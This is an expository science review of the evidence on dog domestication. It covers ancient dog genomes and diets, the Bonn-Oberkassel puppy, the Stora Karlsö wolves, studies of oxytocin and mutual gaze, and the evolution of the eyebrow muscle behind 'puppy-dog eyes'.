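Isotopes can't show whether an animal was a dog or a wolf. At Gough's Cave, the people, the dogs and the wolf all had a similar place in the food chain, and different diets can leave the same isotope signature. The wolf may have lived close to people, or Ice Age wolves, dogs and people may have eaten similar food whether or not they lived near each other. Marsh and colleagues could not choose between these explanations because they had no isotope data on wolves of the period from places where people did not live.

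### One population of dogs, several human peoples

The dogs from Pınarbaşı and Gough's Cave lived about 1,500 years apart at opposite ends of the known range of Ice Age dogs, yet they are genetically closer to each other than to any other dog in the study. Their most recent common ancestor in the female line lived about 16,900 years ago (plausibly 18,600 to 15,900). Marsh and colleagues infer that a single dog population spread across Europe and Anatolia between about 18,500 and 14,000 years ago.

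The people these dogs lived with differed much more than the dogs did. Archaeologists assign the sites to three groups with different ancestry and tools: the Magdalenian people of western Europe, the Epigravettian people who expanded from further south and east, and the hunter-gatherers of Anatolia. The first two had probably separated by 24,000 to 21,000 years ago, well before the dogs spread, so the dogs must have passed from one people to another.

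Marsh and colleagues think it most likely that dogs travelled with the Epigravettian expansion about 16,000 years ago and that Magdalenian groups got them from the newcomers. The people at Gough's Cave have no detectable Epigravettian ancestry, so they seem to have acquired dogs without having children with the people who brought them. A possible dog from Erralla Cave in Spain, more than 17,000 years old, could mean that Magdalenian people had dogs somewhat earlier, but its identification rests on short fragments of mitochondrial DNA. The team does not rule out other networks of exchange. Genomes also can't show whether Magdalenian groups were given dogs, stole them, or took in strays.

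### Travelling together

Over a longer period, the ancestry of dogs and people does tend to match. Marsh and colleagues collected genomes from 35 sites in Eurasia and North America where both species were present, from the late Ice Age to the medieval period. For each of the 595 pairs of sites, they measured how similar the people were to each other and how similar the dogs were. Sites close together in place or time tend to have similar people and similar dogs anyway, so the team used a test that accounts for both kinds of distance. The remaining correlation was about 0.40, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

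A correlation of 0.40 means that similarity between people accounts for only about a sixth (0.40² = 0.16) of the remaining variation in similarity between dogs, which leaves room for many exceptions. The dogs from Pınarbaşı and Gough's Cave, for example, are far more similar to each other than the people from the two sites are.

In *Genomic evidence for the Holocene codispersal of dogs and humans*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar match further east. Their 73 ancient dog genomes, 17 of them new, span nearly 10,000 years and range from East Asia to the western steppe. The dogs' ancestry changed several times when hunter-gatherers, farmers or herders moved into a region. About 4,000 years ago, for example, people from the steppe introduced metalworking to western China and brought their own dogs. Northern hunter-gatherers were exchanging dogs related to today's Siberian huskies at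 least 11,000 years ago, according to *Paleogenomics* (2025), a statement from LMU, the Munich university where some of the team work.

In the same statement, Lachie Scarsbrook, a leading member of both teams, argues that people kept "a distinct sense of ownership" towards their dogs instead of adopting local ones. The arrival of farming in Europe fits his argument less well. Farmers who moved in from south-west Asia changed the ancestry of Europe's people more than that of its dogs. Bergström and colleagues conclude that the earlier hunter-gatherers' dogs contributed substantially to the farmers' dogs, and probably to modern European ones. The farmers evidently took on local dogs, or at least let them breed with their own.

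Shared migration also differs from coevolution. If people take their dogs into a new region, the ancestry of both species there will change together, even if neither affects the other's evolution. House mice that travelled in farmers' grain could produce the same kind of correlation. The correlation does establish a lasting association between dogs and people, because dogs living independently of people would have had no reason to move whenever people did.

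### Burials and fish

At Gough's Cave, people shaped human skulls into cups and engraved human bones, and archaeologists believe they ate their dead as part of a funeral rite. People also altered the dogs' remains, most noticeably by piercing a hole through the back of a jaw. At Pınarbaşı, people buried newborn and young dogs in the same area as their own dead. Marsh and colleagues interpret both as signs that people extended their customs for the dead to dogs.

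This is good evidence that dogs meant something to people, but it doesn't show how the dogs fared while alive. Nobody knows why the pups at Pınarbaşı died. In later periods, people sometimes killed dogs to bury them with a human.

Nitrogen isotope values from Pınarbaşı suggest that both people and dogs ate food from fresh water. The layers where people lived are full of the bones of small fish, which they probably caught in nets. Dogs are unlikely to have caught many such fish themselves, so they probably got them from people.

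However, the Pınarbaşı canids in this analysis were newborns, whose bones form in the womb from what the mother eats. The values therefore describe the diet of a few nursing or pregnant females. Researchers have to assume that nitrogen values in a mother and her unborn pups are nearly the same, but they aren't sure of this. The sample is also small, with only four humans and eight canids from the two sites together.

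The press material makes a stronger claim than the paper. In the University of York's *Ancient DNA reveals earliest known dogs lived alongside Ice Age humans*, Lizzie Hodgson, who worked on the isotopes, says the dogs' diet closely matched that of local people and suggests that people were actively feeding them. The paper reports that the dogs' isotope signatures differed from the humans', though both diets included aquatic food, and it concludes only that people fed the dogs "directly or indirectly". Eating fish from someone's hand and eating fish heads off a rubbish heap leave the same nitrogen signature in a dog's bones, so this evidence fits scavenging as well as deliberate feeding.

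### The sick puppy at Bonn-Oberkassel

Better evidence of deliberate care comes from a quarry near Bonn, where people buried a man of about 40, a woman of about 25 and a young dog. They sprinkled the grave with red iron oxide, covered it with basalt blocks and left objects in it, including an elk carved from antler and a bear's penis bone. In *A new look at an old dog*, Janssens, Giemsch and colleagues (2018) found that one of the teeth came from a second, older and smaller dog, and suggest that this tooth was also a grave gift.

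The young dog weighed about 15 kilograms and died at around 27 or 28 weeks. Serious illness interrupts the growth of tooth enamel and leaves a line. The team inferred from the position of these lines that the dog had been ill at 19, 21 and 23 weeks. It also had severe gum disease, which is very unusual in so young an animal. Janssens and colleagues built their argument on this evidence in four steps.

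1. The enamel lines came from serious illness, and not from damage in the ground.
2. The illness was probably canine distemper, a virus that kills most infected dogs within about three weeks.
3. A puppy that sick could have survived only if people kept it warm and clean and gave it water for several weeks.
4. A sick, untrained puppy was of no use to anyone, so people nursed it out of affection.

The first step is fairly secure, as the human teeth in the same grave have no such marks. The second is weaker because vets diagnose distemper from soft tissue, which has not survived, and in other mammals similar lines can follow malnutrition, stress or other infections. Janssens and colleagues call the distemper diagnosis likely but not definitive. To support the third step, they cite a survey of 544 unvaccinated adult dogs and wolves, none of which had these lines, presumably because infected pups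 had died. But they also put deaths in the second week of the disease at 80 to 90 per cent, so a few dogs survive. Repeated illness lowered this puppy's chances, and human care remains the best explanation of its survival.

The motive is harder to infer. A sick puppy can't help in the hunt, but it may be able to a few months later, so people could have nursed it out of affection, for its future use, or both. Others have also repeated the hypothesis more confidently. Marsh and colleagues, citing this work, describe the dog's condition as one that "would have been lethal if not for prolonged human care".

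### Wolves on Stora Karlsö

People may also have lived closely with wolves that never became dogs. Stora Karlsö is a Baltic island of about 2.5 square kilometres, some 80 kilometres from the Swedish mainland and never connected to it by land. In a cave on the island, archaeologists found the remains of several canids among thousands of bones left by seal hunters and later farmers. Girdland-Flink, Bergström and colleagues (2025), in *Gray wolves in an anthropogenic context on a small island*, sequenced two of the canids, one from about 4,700 years ago and the other from about 3,200 years ago.

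Both animals were wolves with no significant sign of dog ancestry, although so little DNA survived that a small share can't be ruled out. They had eaten a good deal of seafood. The older one's diet seems to have been rich in fish, which wolves would have struggled to catch around an island without shallow rivers or estuaries. The younger one was small for a wolf, and a diseased foreleg had probably limited its movement for a long time. It also had less genetic diversity than any of the 72 other ancient wolves compared, which could be because people had bred a few captive animals for generations or because it came from a small wild population.

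Stockholm University's *Ancient wolves on remote Baltic Sea island reveal link to prehistoric humans* (2025) presents transport by people as the only possible explanation for the wolves' presence on the island, but the paper itself allows that they could have arrived by themselves. Luc Janssens, who led the Bonn-Oberkassel study, and David Mech argued in a 2026 letter that this was more likely, and that the wolves had crossed the sea ice and eaten seals. In *Reply to Janssens and Mech* (Girdland-Flink, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), the team answered that the southern Baltic seldom freezes for long enough, that nobody has observed wolves crossing the Baltic, and that the older wolf's isotopes indicate fish rather than seal. They still favour transport by people, and point out that they never claimed anyone had cared for the wolf with the bad leg.

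If people did bring these wolves to the island, they did so more than 9,000 years after dogs had spread across Europe, and people on the island also had dogs. Nothing suggests that the wolves gave rise to a new domestic animal. Archaeologists use small size, low genetic diversity, an unusual diet and bones in a human settlement as signs of domestication, yet all four occur together here in animals that were wolves by ancestry. A similar find from 25,000 years ago would therefore be hard to interpret, because it might come from the ancestors of dogs or from tame wolves that left no descendants.

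### Before the first known dogs

Domestication, which the scavenging and pup-adoption accounts try to explain, was already well advanced by the time of the Pınarbaşı dog. Dogs had split into eastern and western lineages by at least 15,800 years ago. Bergström and colleagues found that the Kesslerloch dog shares ancestry with later dogs worldwide, which counts against the idea that Ice Age Europeans domesticated their dogs entirely separately. But neither study locates the original population, and no known remains clearly date from the first stages of domestication. Greger Larson, who worked on the skull study and both 2026 genome studies, said in a University of Exeter statement that those stages are "still hidden from view".

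Genomes show that the tamer animals stayed largely apart from ordinary wolves, which both accounts have to explain. Pigs and cattle interbred extensively with wild boar and aurochs after people brought them to Europe, whereas European dogs have picked up little or no wolf ancestry in more than 15,000 years of sharing the continent with wolves. The main exception is in the Near East, where one 7,000-year-old dog from Israel got up to a fifth of its ancestry from local wolves. DNA doesn't show whether the dogs' choice of mates, human control or the early death of hybrid pups kept the two populations from mixing.

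Whether people gained from these dogs is even harder to establish. Laurent Frantz, who co-led the Marsh study, argues in a statement from the Bavarian natural history collections (SNSB, *Oldest dog DNA in world discovered*) that people with limited resources would not have kept and exchanged dogs unless the dogs served a purpose, perhaps as an alarm system. That is plausible, and bears had returned to much of Europe by then. But Aboriginal Australians raised dingo pups for company and let many of them go hungry, so people can value an animal without needing it. Even if the dogs were useful guards, the relationship was mutualistic only if the families they guarded left more descendants as a result, which graves cannot show.

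These studies used human genomes to trace ancestry and did not test for heritable changes in people from living with dogs. To find any, researchers would have to compare groups that kept dogs with otherwise similar groups that did not. By 14,000 years ago, dogs were so widespread in western Eurasia that groups without them may be hard to identify.

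## Experiments on mutual gaze and oxytocin

Experiments on living pairs can show how a dog and a person affect each other's bodies, which graves and ancient genomes cannot. Many of these experiments measure oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, nursing and social bonding in mammals. The best known come from a Japanese team that includes Miho Nagasawa and Takefumi Kikusui of Azabu University. In 2015 the team proposed that a dog's gaze starts the same hormonal exchange with its owner that bonds a mother and her baby, and that this exchange may have helped humans and dogs coevolve.

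### The feedback between mothers and infants

Oxytocin makes the womb contract during birth and helps to release milk. It also acts in the brain, where it influences how a mother treats her young. Studies of rodents suggest a sequence, which Smithsonian Magazine described when it reported the dog experiments:

1. The pup seeks contact with its mother.
2. The mother's brain releases oxytocin.
3. She nurtures the pup more.
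4. The pup releases more oxytocin itself, and seeks contact again.

Because the last step leads back to the first, this is a positive feedback loop. Human mothers and babies also release oxytocin when they gaze at each other. In *Dogs hijack the human bonding pathway*, MacLean and Hare (2015) compare the dog findings with experiments in which researchers gave oxytocin to human parents. The parents behaved more affectionately, and their infants showed similar effects.

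### Dogs, wolves and a nasal spray

In *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds* (2015), Nagasawa, Mitsui and colleagues first let 30 dogs of various breeds spend 30 minutes with their owners. They measured oxytocin in the dogs' and owners' urine before and after, and timed how long each dog looked at its owner's face. They then did the same with 11 wolves and the people who had hand-raised them.

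The team divided the dogs into a long-gaze group and a short-gaze group. Oxytocin rose in the long-gaze dogs and their owners. It stayed about level in the short-gaze dogs and their owners, and did not rise in the wolves or their owners. Across the dogs, the correlation between gaze length and the rise in the owner's oxytocin was 0.53. According to figures the team published later, the wolves gazed at their owners for an average of 0.2 seconds in five minutes, compared with 58 seconds for the dogs. The wolves' owners still touched them for an average of 34 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for the dogs' owners.

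A correlation can't show whether gazing raises oxytocin or whether fond owners have both higher oxytocin and attentive dogs. The team therefore sprayed either oxytocin or salt water into the noses of 27 other dogs. Each dog then spent half an hour in a room with its owner and two strangers, none of whom could start contact with it. Female dogs that had received oxytocin looked at their owners for longer, and the owners' oxytocin rose. Male dogs showed no such effect. Oxytocin did not rise in the dogs' urine, even in the females.

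### Which links the experiments tested

The proposed loop has four links, and the two experiments support them unevenly.

| Link | Evidence from 2015 | Did the team manipulate the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| The dog looks at its owner, and the owner's oxytocin rises | A correlation with gaze, and a rise in owners of sprayed female dogs | Only indirectly, by changing the dog's hormone level |
| The owner's oxytocin rises, and the owner strokes and talks to the dog more | An inference from behaviour and hormones in the free interaction | No |
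| The owner strokes and talks to the dog, and the dog's oxytocin rises | A correlation in the free interaction | No |
| The dog's oxytocin rises, and it looks at its owner more | A longer gaze after the spray, in females only | Yes |

So the team directly manipulated only the dogs' oxytocin, which is where the last link starts. The spray could have changed a female dog's posture, movement or facial expression as well as her gaze, and any of these might have affected her owner. Nobody gave oxytocin to the owners to see whether they became more affectionate.

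Nagasawa's team later said that oxytocin did not rise in the sprayed dogs because of the ban on starting contact, which would have broken the loop between owner and dog. That is reasonable, but the dogs' oxytocin would also not have risen if there were no loop.

### Criticism of the comparison with wolves

Two published commentaries have the same title as the original paper. In the earlier one, Fiset and Plourde (2015) ask whether dogs show the effect only with people. Dogs show affection to one another by licking and tail wagging, and a young dog reunited with its mother might have the same rise in oxytocin. If so, the rise would be an ordinary mammalian response to a caregiver. The dogs in the experiment were also all adults, so they and their owners could have learned over the years that eye contact feels good. Fiset and Plourde suggest testing puppies.

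They also ask why a loop that evolved in dogs as a species would appear only in those that gazed for a long time. This objection is weaker than the others, because inherited traits vary, and a loop that starts with gazing should have little effect in dogs that rarely gaze. Finally, they point out that at least one of the researchers took part with his own two dogs, although the paper described the participants as blind to its purpose. Someone who knew the hypothesis might have looked at his dogs for longer.

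Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) re-analysed the original data and found that women made up 82 per cent of the dog owners but only 55 per cent of the wolf owners. Oxytocin rose in women with either animal, while in men it stayed level or fell slightly. The difference between women and men narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), and the difference between dog owners and wolf owners was far from significant (p = 0.66). The comparison of dog and wolf owners puts all the dog owners together, whereas the original claim was about those with long-gazing dogs. Even so, the sex of the owners could explain part of what looked like a difference between dogs and wolves. The two groups also started with different hormone levels, so the wolf owners may have had less room for a rise.

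Kekecs and colleagues also object to the way the team compared the species. The team found a significant correlation between gaze and oxytocin in dog owners and none in wolf owners, and concluded that the two differed. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another can come from the same underlying relationship. To test for a difference, researchers have to fit both groups together, for example with

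change in owner's oxytocin = a + b × gaze + c × species + d × (gaze × species),

where species is 1 for dogs and 0 for wolves. The number d then measures how much more steeply oxytocin rises with gaze in dog owners. When Kekecs and colleagues fitted models of this kind, they found no significant difference between the species.

The sample of wolves was too small to settle the matter. With 11 animals, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant at the usual level, so one as strong as the dogs' 0.53 would have fallen short. When Kekecs and colleagues drew random samples of 11 from the dogs' data, 71 per cent showed no significant correlation. They estimated that a fair test would need 44 wolves and 44 dogs, or four measurements from each of 11 wolves and 11 dogs. The wolves also almost never gazed at people, so the study could show little about how a wolf's gaze affects a person.

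The commentaries do not challenge the finding that these dogs looked at their owners far more than these wolves did. They question whether people respond differently to the two species, and whether the dogs' gazing comes from evolution or upbringing. *The Gaze Communications Between Dogs/Cats and Humans* (Koyasu, Kikusui and colleagues, 2020), co-written by members of the original team, restates the loop but accepts that both domestication and a dog's own experience shape how it looks at people.

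### Japanese breeds

If dogs acquired the loop between gaze and oxytocin early in domestication, it should also occur in breeds that split off long ago. In *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner*, Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues (2017) repeated the spray experiment with 22 Shiba, Kai and Shikoku dogs, breeds that are genetically closer to wolves than most European breeds are. Each dog received oxytocin on one day and salt water on another, at least a month apart.

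Dogs of both sexes looked at their owners for longer after being given oxytocin, but the owners' own oxytocin rose only if the dog was female. A longer gaze therefore can't be enough by itself to cause the rise. In a statistical model of the owners' hormone changes, the dog's sex and how much it touched its owner were significant predictors, but the length of the gaze was not. Unexpectedly, owners whose dogs touched them more had smaller rises.

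This time oxytocin also rose in the female dogs, but the team urges caution about this because those dogs happened to start with low levels on the day they received the spray. Some of the hormone in their urine may also have come from the spray. About half the owners were men, and the team found no effect of the owner's sex. That counts somewhat against the explanation from Kekecs and colleagues, though the sample was small.

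The team also recorded the heartbeats of 12 owners. When the dogs had received oxytocin, their owners' hearts beat faster and more evenly, which usually indicates tension. A baby's cry also makes a parent tense, so the owners could have been responding to a call for care. But their tension doesn't fit the popular idea that owners and dogs calm each other by gazing. *Dogs showed lower parasympathetic activity during mutual gazing while owners did not* (2023) found signs that dogs were less relaxed when they gazed at their owners than at strangers, and no detectable change in the owners. The effect was stronger in dogs that had lived with their owners for longer, and the paper suggests that dogs learn to use their gaze.

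### Upbringing or domestication

The wolves in the 2015 study lived in enclosures and the dogs lived in homes, so the study could not separate the effect of species from the effect of way of life. *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs' increased oxytocin release* (Wirobski, Range and colleagues, 2021) separated the two. At the Wolf Science Center in Austria, people had hand-raised 10 wolves and 11 mongrel dogs from the first week of life, staying with them day and night for four or five months. Both species then lived in small packs in outdoor enclosures and trained regularly with people.

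In each test, a woman sat at the fence for five minutes and petted the animal if it came to her, then gave it commands and rewarded it with 15 pieces of sausage. She was either one of the people who had raised the animal or a researcher it knew only by sight. In a control condition, a keeper gave the animal the same amount of sausage without touching it. The team collected urine about an hour later.

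Dogs and wolves both spent more time with the woman who had raised them. Dogs spent 88 per cent of the session in contact with her and wolves 73 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. More petting was not associated with higher oxytocin in either species. The animals' oxytocin was highest after they were given sausage without petting. The women's oxytocin didn't change after they petted either animal.

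The team then gave similar tests to 10 pet dogs. In these tests, more time in contact with the owner did correlate with higher oxytocin, but time in contact with another familiar person did not.

| | Raised by hand, living in a pack | Living in a home |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | No link between petting and oxytocin | A link when the owner did the petting |
| Wolves | No link between petting and oxytocin | Not tested |

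The pack dogs were domesticated too, so domestication alone isn't enough to produce the response. It may still be necessary, but the study couldn't test that because it included no wolves living in homes, which are seldom practical or safe to study. The team also analysed the pet dogs separately and contrasted a significant result in one group with a non-significant result in another, a weakness that Kekecs and colleagues criticised in the earlier work. Half the pet dogs were neutered, unlike the pack dogs, and neutering may alter the oxytocin system. Because the team timed touch and not gaze, the study doesn't directly test the gaze-oxytocin loop proposed in 2015. It does weaken the case for attributing a hormonal difference between pet dogs and captive wolves to evolution.

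### Other attempts to find the effect

Before 2015, researchers mostly measured oxytocin in blood. *Psychosocial and Psychophysiological Effects of Human-Animal Interactions* (2012) describes several such studies. In one, oxytocin rose in both people and dogs after 5 to 24 minutes of stroking, and rose more when the dog was the person's own. In another, three minutes of stroking and talking raised oxytocin in women and their male dogs. In a third, oxytocin rose in women who came home from work to their dogs, but fell in men. The men's oxytocin fell more when they sat and read without the dog.

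Later studies have been less encouraging. Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues tested 20 women and their dogs with unusually thorough controls in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship* (2019). In one session the owner cuddled her own dog for 15 minutes, stroking it, talking to it and looking into its eyes. In others she cuddled a different dog, cuddled a furry toy while her dog looked on, or stroked her dog with an artificial hand while facing away in dark sunglasses. Each dog also had a session with a person it knew less well. Neither the kind of contact nor the familiarity of the partner affected urinary oxytocin in the women or the dogs. *Canine Endogenous Oxytocin Responses to Dog-Walking and Affiliative Human–Dog Interactions* (2019) reported no substantial change in oxytocin in 26 dogs after a walk or affectionate contact, however strong the owner said the bond was.

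Results for children are mixed. In *Effects of Human-Animal Interaction on Salivary and Urinary Oxytocin* (2024), Gnanadesikan, King and colleagues invited 55 children aged 8 to 10 to play with their own dog, with an unfamiliar Labrador and alone with toys, on separate visits. The children's salivary oxytocin fell in all three conditions, by a median of 14 per cent when they played alone, 12 per cent with the Labrador and 8 per cent with their own dog. Their urinary oxytocin showed no clear change. The pet dogs' salivary oxytocin rose by a median of 7 per cent, while the Labrador's tended to fall.

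Children who spent more time face to face with their own dog had a somewhat higher salivary oxytocin response, as the 2015 hypothesis predicts. However, the team estimated 24 associations between behaviour and hormones, and the margin of error for this one only just excluded zero. Time spent face to face had no clear association with the dogs' oxytocin, or with the children's urinary oxytocin when they were with their own dog.

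Other experiments that gave dogs oxytocin have had mixed results. *Conserved and differing functions of the endocrine system across different social systems* (2024) reports that in a 2014 experiment by members of the Japanese group, 16 dogs that received oxytocin became more affectionate towards both their owners and other dogs. This suggests that oxytocin has a general social effect rather than one specific to people. Turcsán, Román and colleagues (2022), in *Intranasal Oxytocin Improves Social Behavior in Laboratory Beagle Dogs*, found a benefit in 36 beagles. But when Thielke, Rosenlicht and colleagues (2017), in *Nasally-Administered Oxytocin Has Limited Effects on Owner-Directed Attachment Behavior in Pet Dogs*, gave the spray to 40 pet dogs, the dogs did not seek more contact with their owners, and in the opening phase of the test they sought less.

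Counting positive and negative results would be misleading, because journals are more likely to publish positive ones. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues call for an overall assessment that allows for this bias, and the editorial *Oxytocin and Social Behaviour in Dogs and Other (Self-)Domesticated Species* (2019) also describes the literature as apparently skewed towards positive findings. Two reviews from 2025 don't provide such an assessment. *Evidence of Physiological Co-Modulation During Human-Animal Interaction* covers studies that measured people and animals simultaneously, but summarises them in words without combining them into a single estimate. *A Scoping Review on Salivary Oxytocin and Vasopressin Measurement in the Dog*, by De Santis, Soncin and colleagues, found that oxytocin generally rose in dogs after 5 to 10 minutes of controlled, friendly contact. It didn't change in therapy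 dogs at work or in dogs out for a walk, and it fell in dogs that resisted the saliva swab or didn't relax while people stroked them.

Meanwhile, some writers still present the loop as settled. *Neurobiology of Pet Loss Grief* (2026) describes the 2015 study as having demonstrated it.

### Measuring oxytocin

Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Oxytocin influences bonding by acting in the brain, but researchers can't easily sample a living brain, so they measure the hormone in blood, saliva or urine. Gnanadesikan and colleagues note that nobody knows how closely these levels follow oxytocin release in the brain.

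*Well-Being Indicators in Autistic Children and Therapy Dogs During a Group Intervention* (2025) notes that taking blood can hurt and frighten the subject, and that the level of oxytocin in blood can change within 90 seconds of a stimulus. A blood sample may therefore miss a brief rise or reflect the effect of the needle.

Saliva is easier to collect, but De Santis and colleagues found that the oxytocin reading depends on the type of swab, how the researcher makes the dog salivate, and the laboratory test. Most laboratories use tests with antibodies that bind to oxytocin. These tests can give much higher readings than mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. One antibody test gave results in nanograms per millilitre, while another gave them in picograms, a unit a thousand times smaller.

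Urine collects over time, so it smooths out brief changes. It is also more dilute in someone who has drunk a lot of water, and researchers have to correct for this. One method uses specific gravity, the density of the urine relative to water:

corrected oxytocin = measured oxytocin × ((average specific gravity − 1) ÷ (sample's specific gravity − 1))^z.

The conventional formula sets z to 1. Gnanadesikan and colleagues found that the results still depended on dilution with this setting, and that the best values of z were 0.54 for dogs and 0.26 for children. If a child's urine is twice as concentrated as average, the conventional correction halves the oxytocin reading, while the adjusted one lowers it by only about a sixth. The conventional correction could therefore make a change in how much a child drank look like a change in affection.

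In the same study, oxytocin levels in saliva and urine were essentially uncorrelated in both children and dogs. The team took the second saliva sample after 15 minutes and the second urine sample after 50, which might explain some of the mismatch. Readings of a single pooled batch of human urine also varied by 36 per cent between laboratory plates. The team reduced this problem by testing all of a person's samples on one plate, but the variation was still large compared with the changes they were looking for.

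Even an accurate oxytocin measurement would be hard to interpret. Wirobski and colleagues recorded the highest levels after food, and hungry wolves had more oxytocin than fed ones. Hard exercise can raise it too. So a rise after an hour with a dog doesn't necessarily reflect attachment to the dog.

### The bond, the hormone and coevolution

The slogan that dogs and people evolved to love each other combines three claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

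Even if the null results for oxytocin are right, other findings show that dogs and their owners bond. In an unfamiliar room, dogs explore and play more when their owner is present than when only a stranger is, much as young children do with a parent. They are also calmer in a threatening situation and better at solving problems when their owner is there. When mothers look at pictures of their child and of their dog, some of the same brain areas are active.

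It is plausible but unsettled that the bond between people and dogs works through oxytocin in both. The hormone has changed little during vertebrate evolution, and both species inherited it from shared ancestors. It would be surprising if it played no part in their attachment. But a loop in which each partner's oxytocin reliably raises the other's is a much more specific claim, and nobody has shown the whole loop in one experiment.

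Coevolution has the least support. Comparing dogs with wolves can test only whether dogs changed. The experiments make no comparison that could reveal a heritable change in people, such as one between populations with long and short histories of keeping dogs. *Dog-Owner Attachment Is Associated With Oxytocin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms in Both Parties* (2018) links attachment in Border Collies to variants of the oxytocin receptor gene in both the dogs and their owners. Selection can act on such variation, but the finding doesn't show that dogs exerted any selection on people.

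For comparison, *A Study on the Attachment to Pets* describes an experiment in which an oxytocin spray made male but not female cats look at people more. Few people would conclude from this result that cats had altered human evolution.

### Hijacking a parental response

MacLean and Hare propose an explanation that doesn't require humans to have evolved in response to dogs. People already had a system that rewarded them for looking after babies, and dogs evolved behaviour and looks that triggered it, including a readiness to stare into our eyes and, perhaps, to raise their eyebrows. Evolution often reuses old mechanisms. Once dogs could prompt parental care, the existing feedback would have maintained the bond, and dogs probably found it rewarding too.

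This is a simpler explanation than coevolution, and it fits the records of women nursing wolf and dingo pups. If people already felt tender towards wolf pups, the human side of the bond could have existed before dogs did. The re-analysis by Kekecs and colleagues also supports this explanation. If oxytocin does rise in women with hand-raised wolves, the human response doesn't depend on anything unique to dogs.

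Robots offer another test because they share no evolutionary history with us. *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots* (2025) measured urinary oxytocin in people as they got to know a dog and an AIBO, a robot dog. The levels did not differ significantly between the two partners at the beginning, middle or end of the bonding period, although the difference at the end was close to significant (p = 0.06). The sample was too small to show that people respond equally to both, and similar levels don't prove that either partner raised oxytocin. Larger studies of this kind could show the fewest features a partner needs to prompt an oxytocin response, a question that people's attachment to chatbots also raises.

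The hijacking account relies heavily on the 2015 experiments, and MacLean and Hare themselves said its implications depend on whether those findings "stand the test of time". It also doesn't rule out later human evolution. If people who responded warmly to dogs raised more children because their dogs guarded or hunted for them, genes for that response could have spread. That would be coevolution built on a hijacked system, but the hormone studies provide no evidence for it.

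"Hijack" also suggests theft, which the mechanism doesn't establish. If dogs receive food and attention that would otherwise go to children, they are closer to parasites. But if they help keep the family safe or fed in return, the same response could sustain a mutualism. Koyasu and colleagues argue that the bond benefits both sides, because dogs get better food and more safety while people become less stressed and healthier, but these are gains in welfare rather than fitness.

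## How dogs differ from wolves raised by people

A pet dog looks at people's faces, follows a pointing finger and gets distressed when its owner leaves. Each of these traits could have one of four origins. Dogs may have evolved it after they split from wolves, or inherited it from the ancestor they share with wolves. Each dog may learn it from living in a home. Or wolves may have lost it since the split, in which case dogs seem special only because wolves changed.

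Researchers take wolf and dog pups from their mothers in the first weeks of life and raise them the same way to rule out learning. Any difference that remains between the two species is probably inherited. If the wolves and dogs share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it. The Austrian oxytocin study used this design.

Most studies of wolves raised by people include only about ten wolves, often from a few litters, and littermates share both genes and upbringing. A difference between dogs and wolves also doesn't show which of them changed, since living wolves are only relatives of the extinct ones that became dogs. Wolf numbers collapsed after the peak of the last ice age, when dogs had already split off, and a shrinking population can lose traits by chance. Living wolves may therefore differ from the common ancestor, although Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues (2022) call them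 an excellent proxy for it in *Human-directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation*. Comparing dogs and wolves with a more distant relative, such as the coyote, can help show whether dogs gained a trait or wolves lost it.

### The muscle behind "puppy-dog eyes"

Dogs can raise the inner ends of their eyebrows, which makes their eyes look larger and their expression seem sad to people. Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, dissected the heads of six dogs and four wild wolves to find the muscle responsible. The dogs generally had it as a distinct muscle, while the wolves had only a few fibres or a small tendon in its place. A second muscle, which pulls the outer corner of the eye towards the ear, was also slighter in the wolves, and one wolf lacked it. Among the dogs, only a Siberian husky, a breed relatively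 close to wolves, lacked one of the two muscles, though the paper's table and text differ on which.

The team also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves for about two minutes each while a stranger stood in front of them. The dogs raised their inner eyebrows a median of 10 times and the wolves twice, and only dogs made the movement at its two highest intensities. An earlier study had found that shelter dogs were adopted sooner if they raised their inner eyebrows more often. Kaminski and colleagues concluded that people had preferred dogs with expressive eyebrows, perhaps without realising it, and so caused the muscle to evolve.

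Both samples had problems. Even if half of all wolves had the muscle, a random sample of four would miss it one time in sixteen (0.5⁴ = 0.0625), and if one wolf in five had it, the sample would miss it 41 per cent of the time. The filmed animals had also grown up in different conditions. The wolves lived in groups in two animal parks, while 20 of the 27 dogs were Staffordshire bull terriers in kennels. Quick adoption helps a dog leave descendants only if it isn't neutered, as Kaminski and colleagues acknowledge.

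The more serious challenge came from other wild canids. In 2024 the anatomist Heather Smith and her colleagues dissected an African wild dog from the Phoenix Zoo and found both muscles, about as large as in domestic dogs. Scientific American's *Puppy-Dog Eyes in Wild Canines Spark Rethink on Dog Evolution* quotes her saying the expression "didn't just evolve for us". They examined only one animal, but larger samples of other species followed.

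| Animal | Number dissected | Inner-eyebrow muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic dog (Kaminski and colleagues) | 6 | Distinct in at least five |
| Grey wolf (Kaminski and colleagues) | 4 | Never a separate muscle |
| African wild dog (Smith's team) | 1 | Well developed |
| Coyote (Cunningham and colleagues) | 10 | Well developed in all |
| Foxes of three species (Sexton and colleagues) | 5 | Absent or hard to distinguish |
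| Four South American species (de Souza-Junior and colleagues) | 12 | Present in all |

Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too*, considered whether their coyotes had inherited the muscle by interbreeding with dogs. They obtained usable DNA from four of the ten coyotes and found no significant dog ancestry. The foxes in *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids* (Sexton, Diogo and colleagues, 2024) make the evidence less clear, but the South American animals in *Beyond Domestication* (de Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues, 2026) belong to a lineage that split from that of wolves and dogs 9 to 10 million years ago.

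The explanation with the fewest evolutionary changes is that the common ancestor of the South American species, African wild dogs, coyotes, wolves and dogs had the muscle, and grey wolves later lost it. If that ancestor lacked it, the muscle must have evolved separately in four lineages, unless some of them inherited it from a later shared ancestor. Anne Burrows, who worked on the 2019 study, told Scientific American that she now wonders whether wolves "are the ones that lost them".

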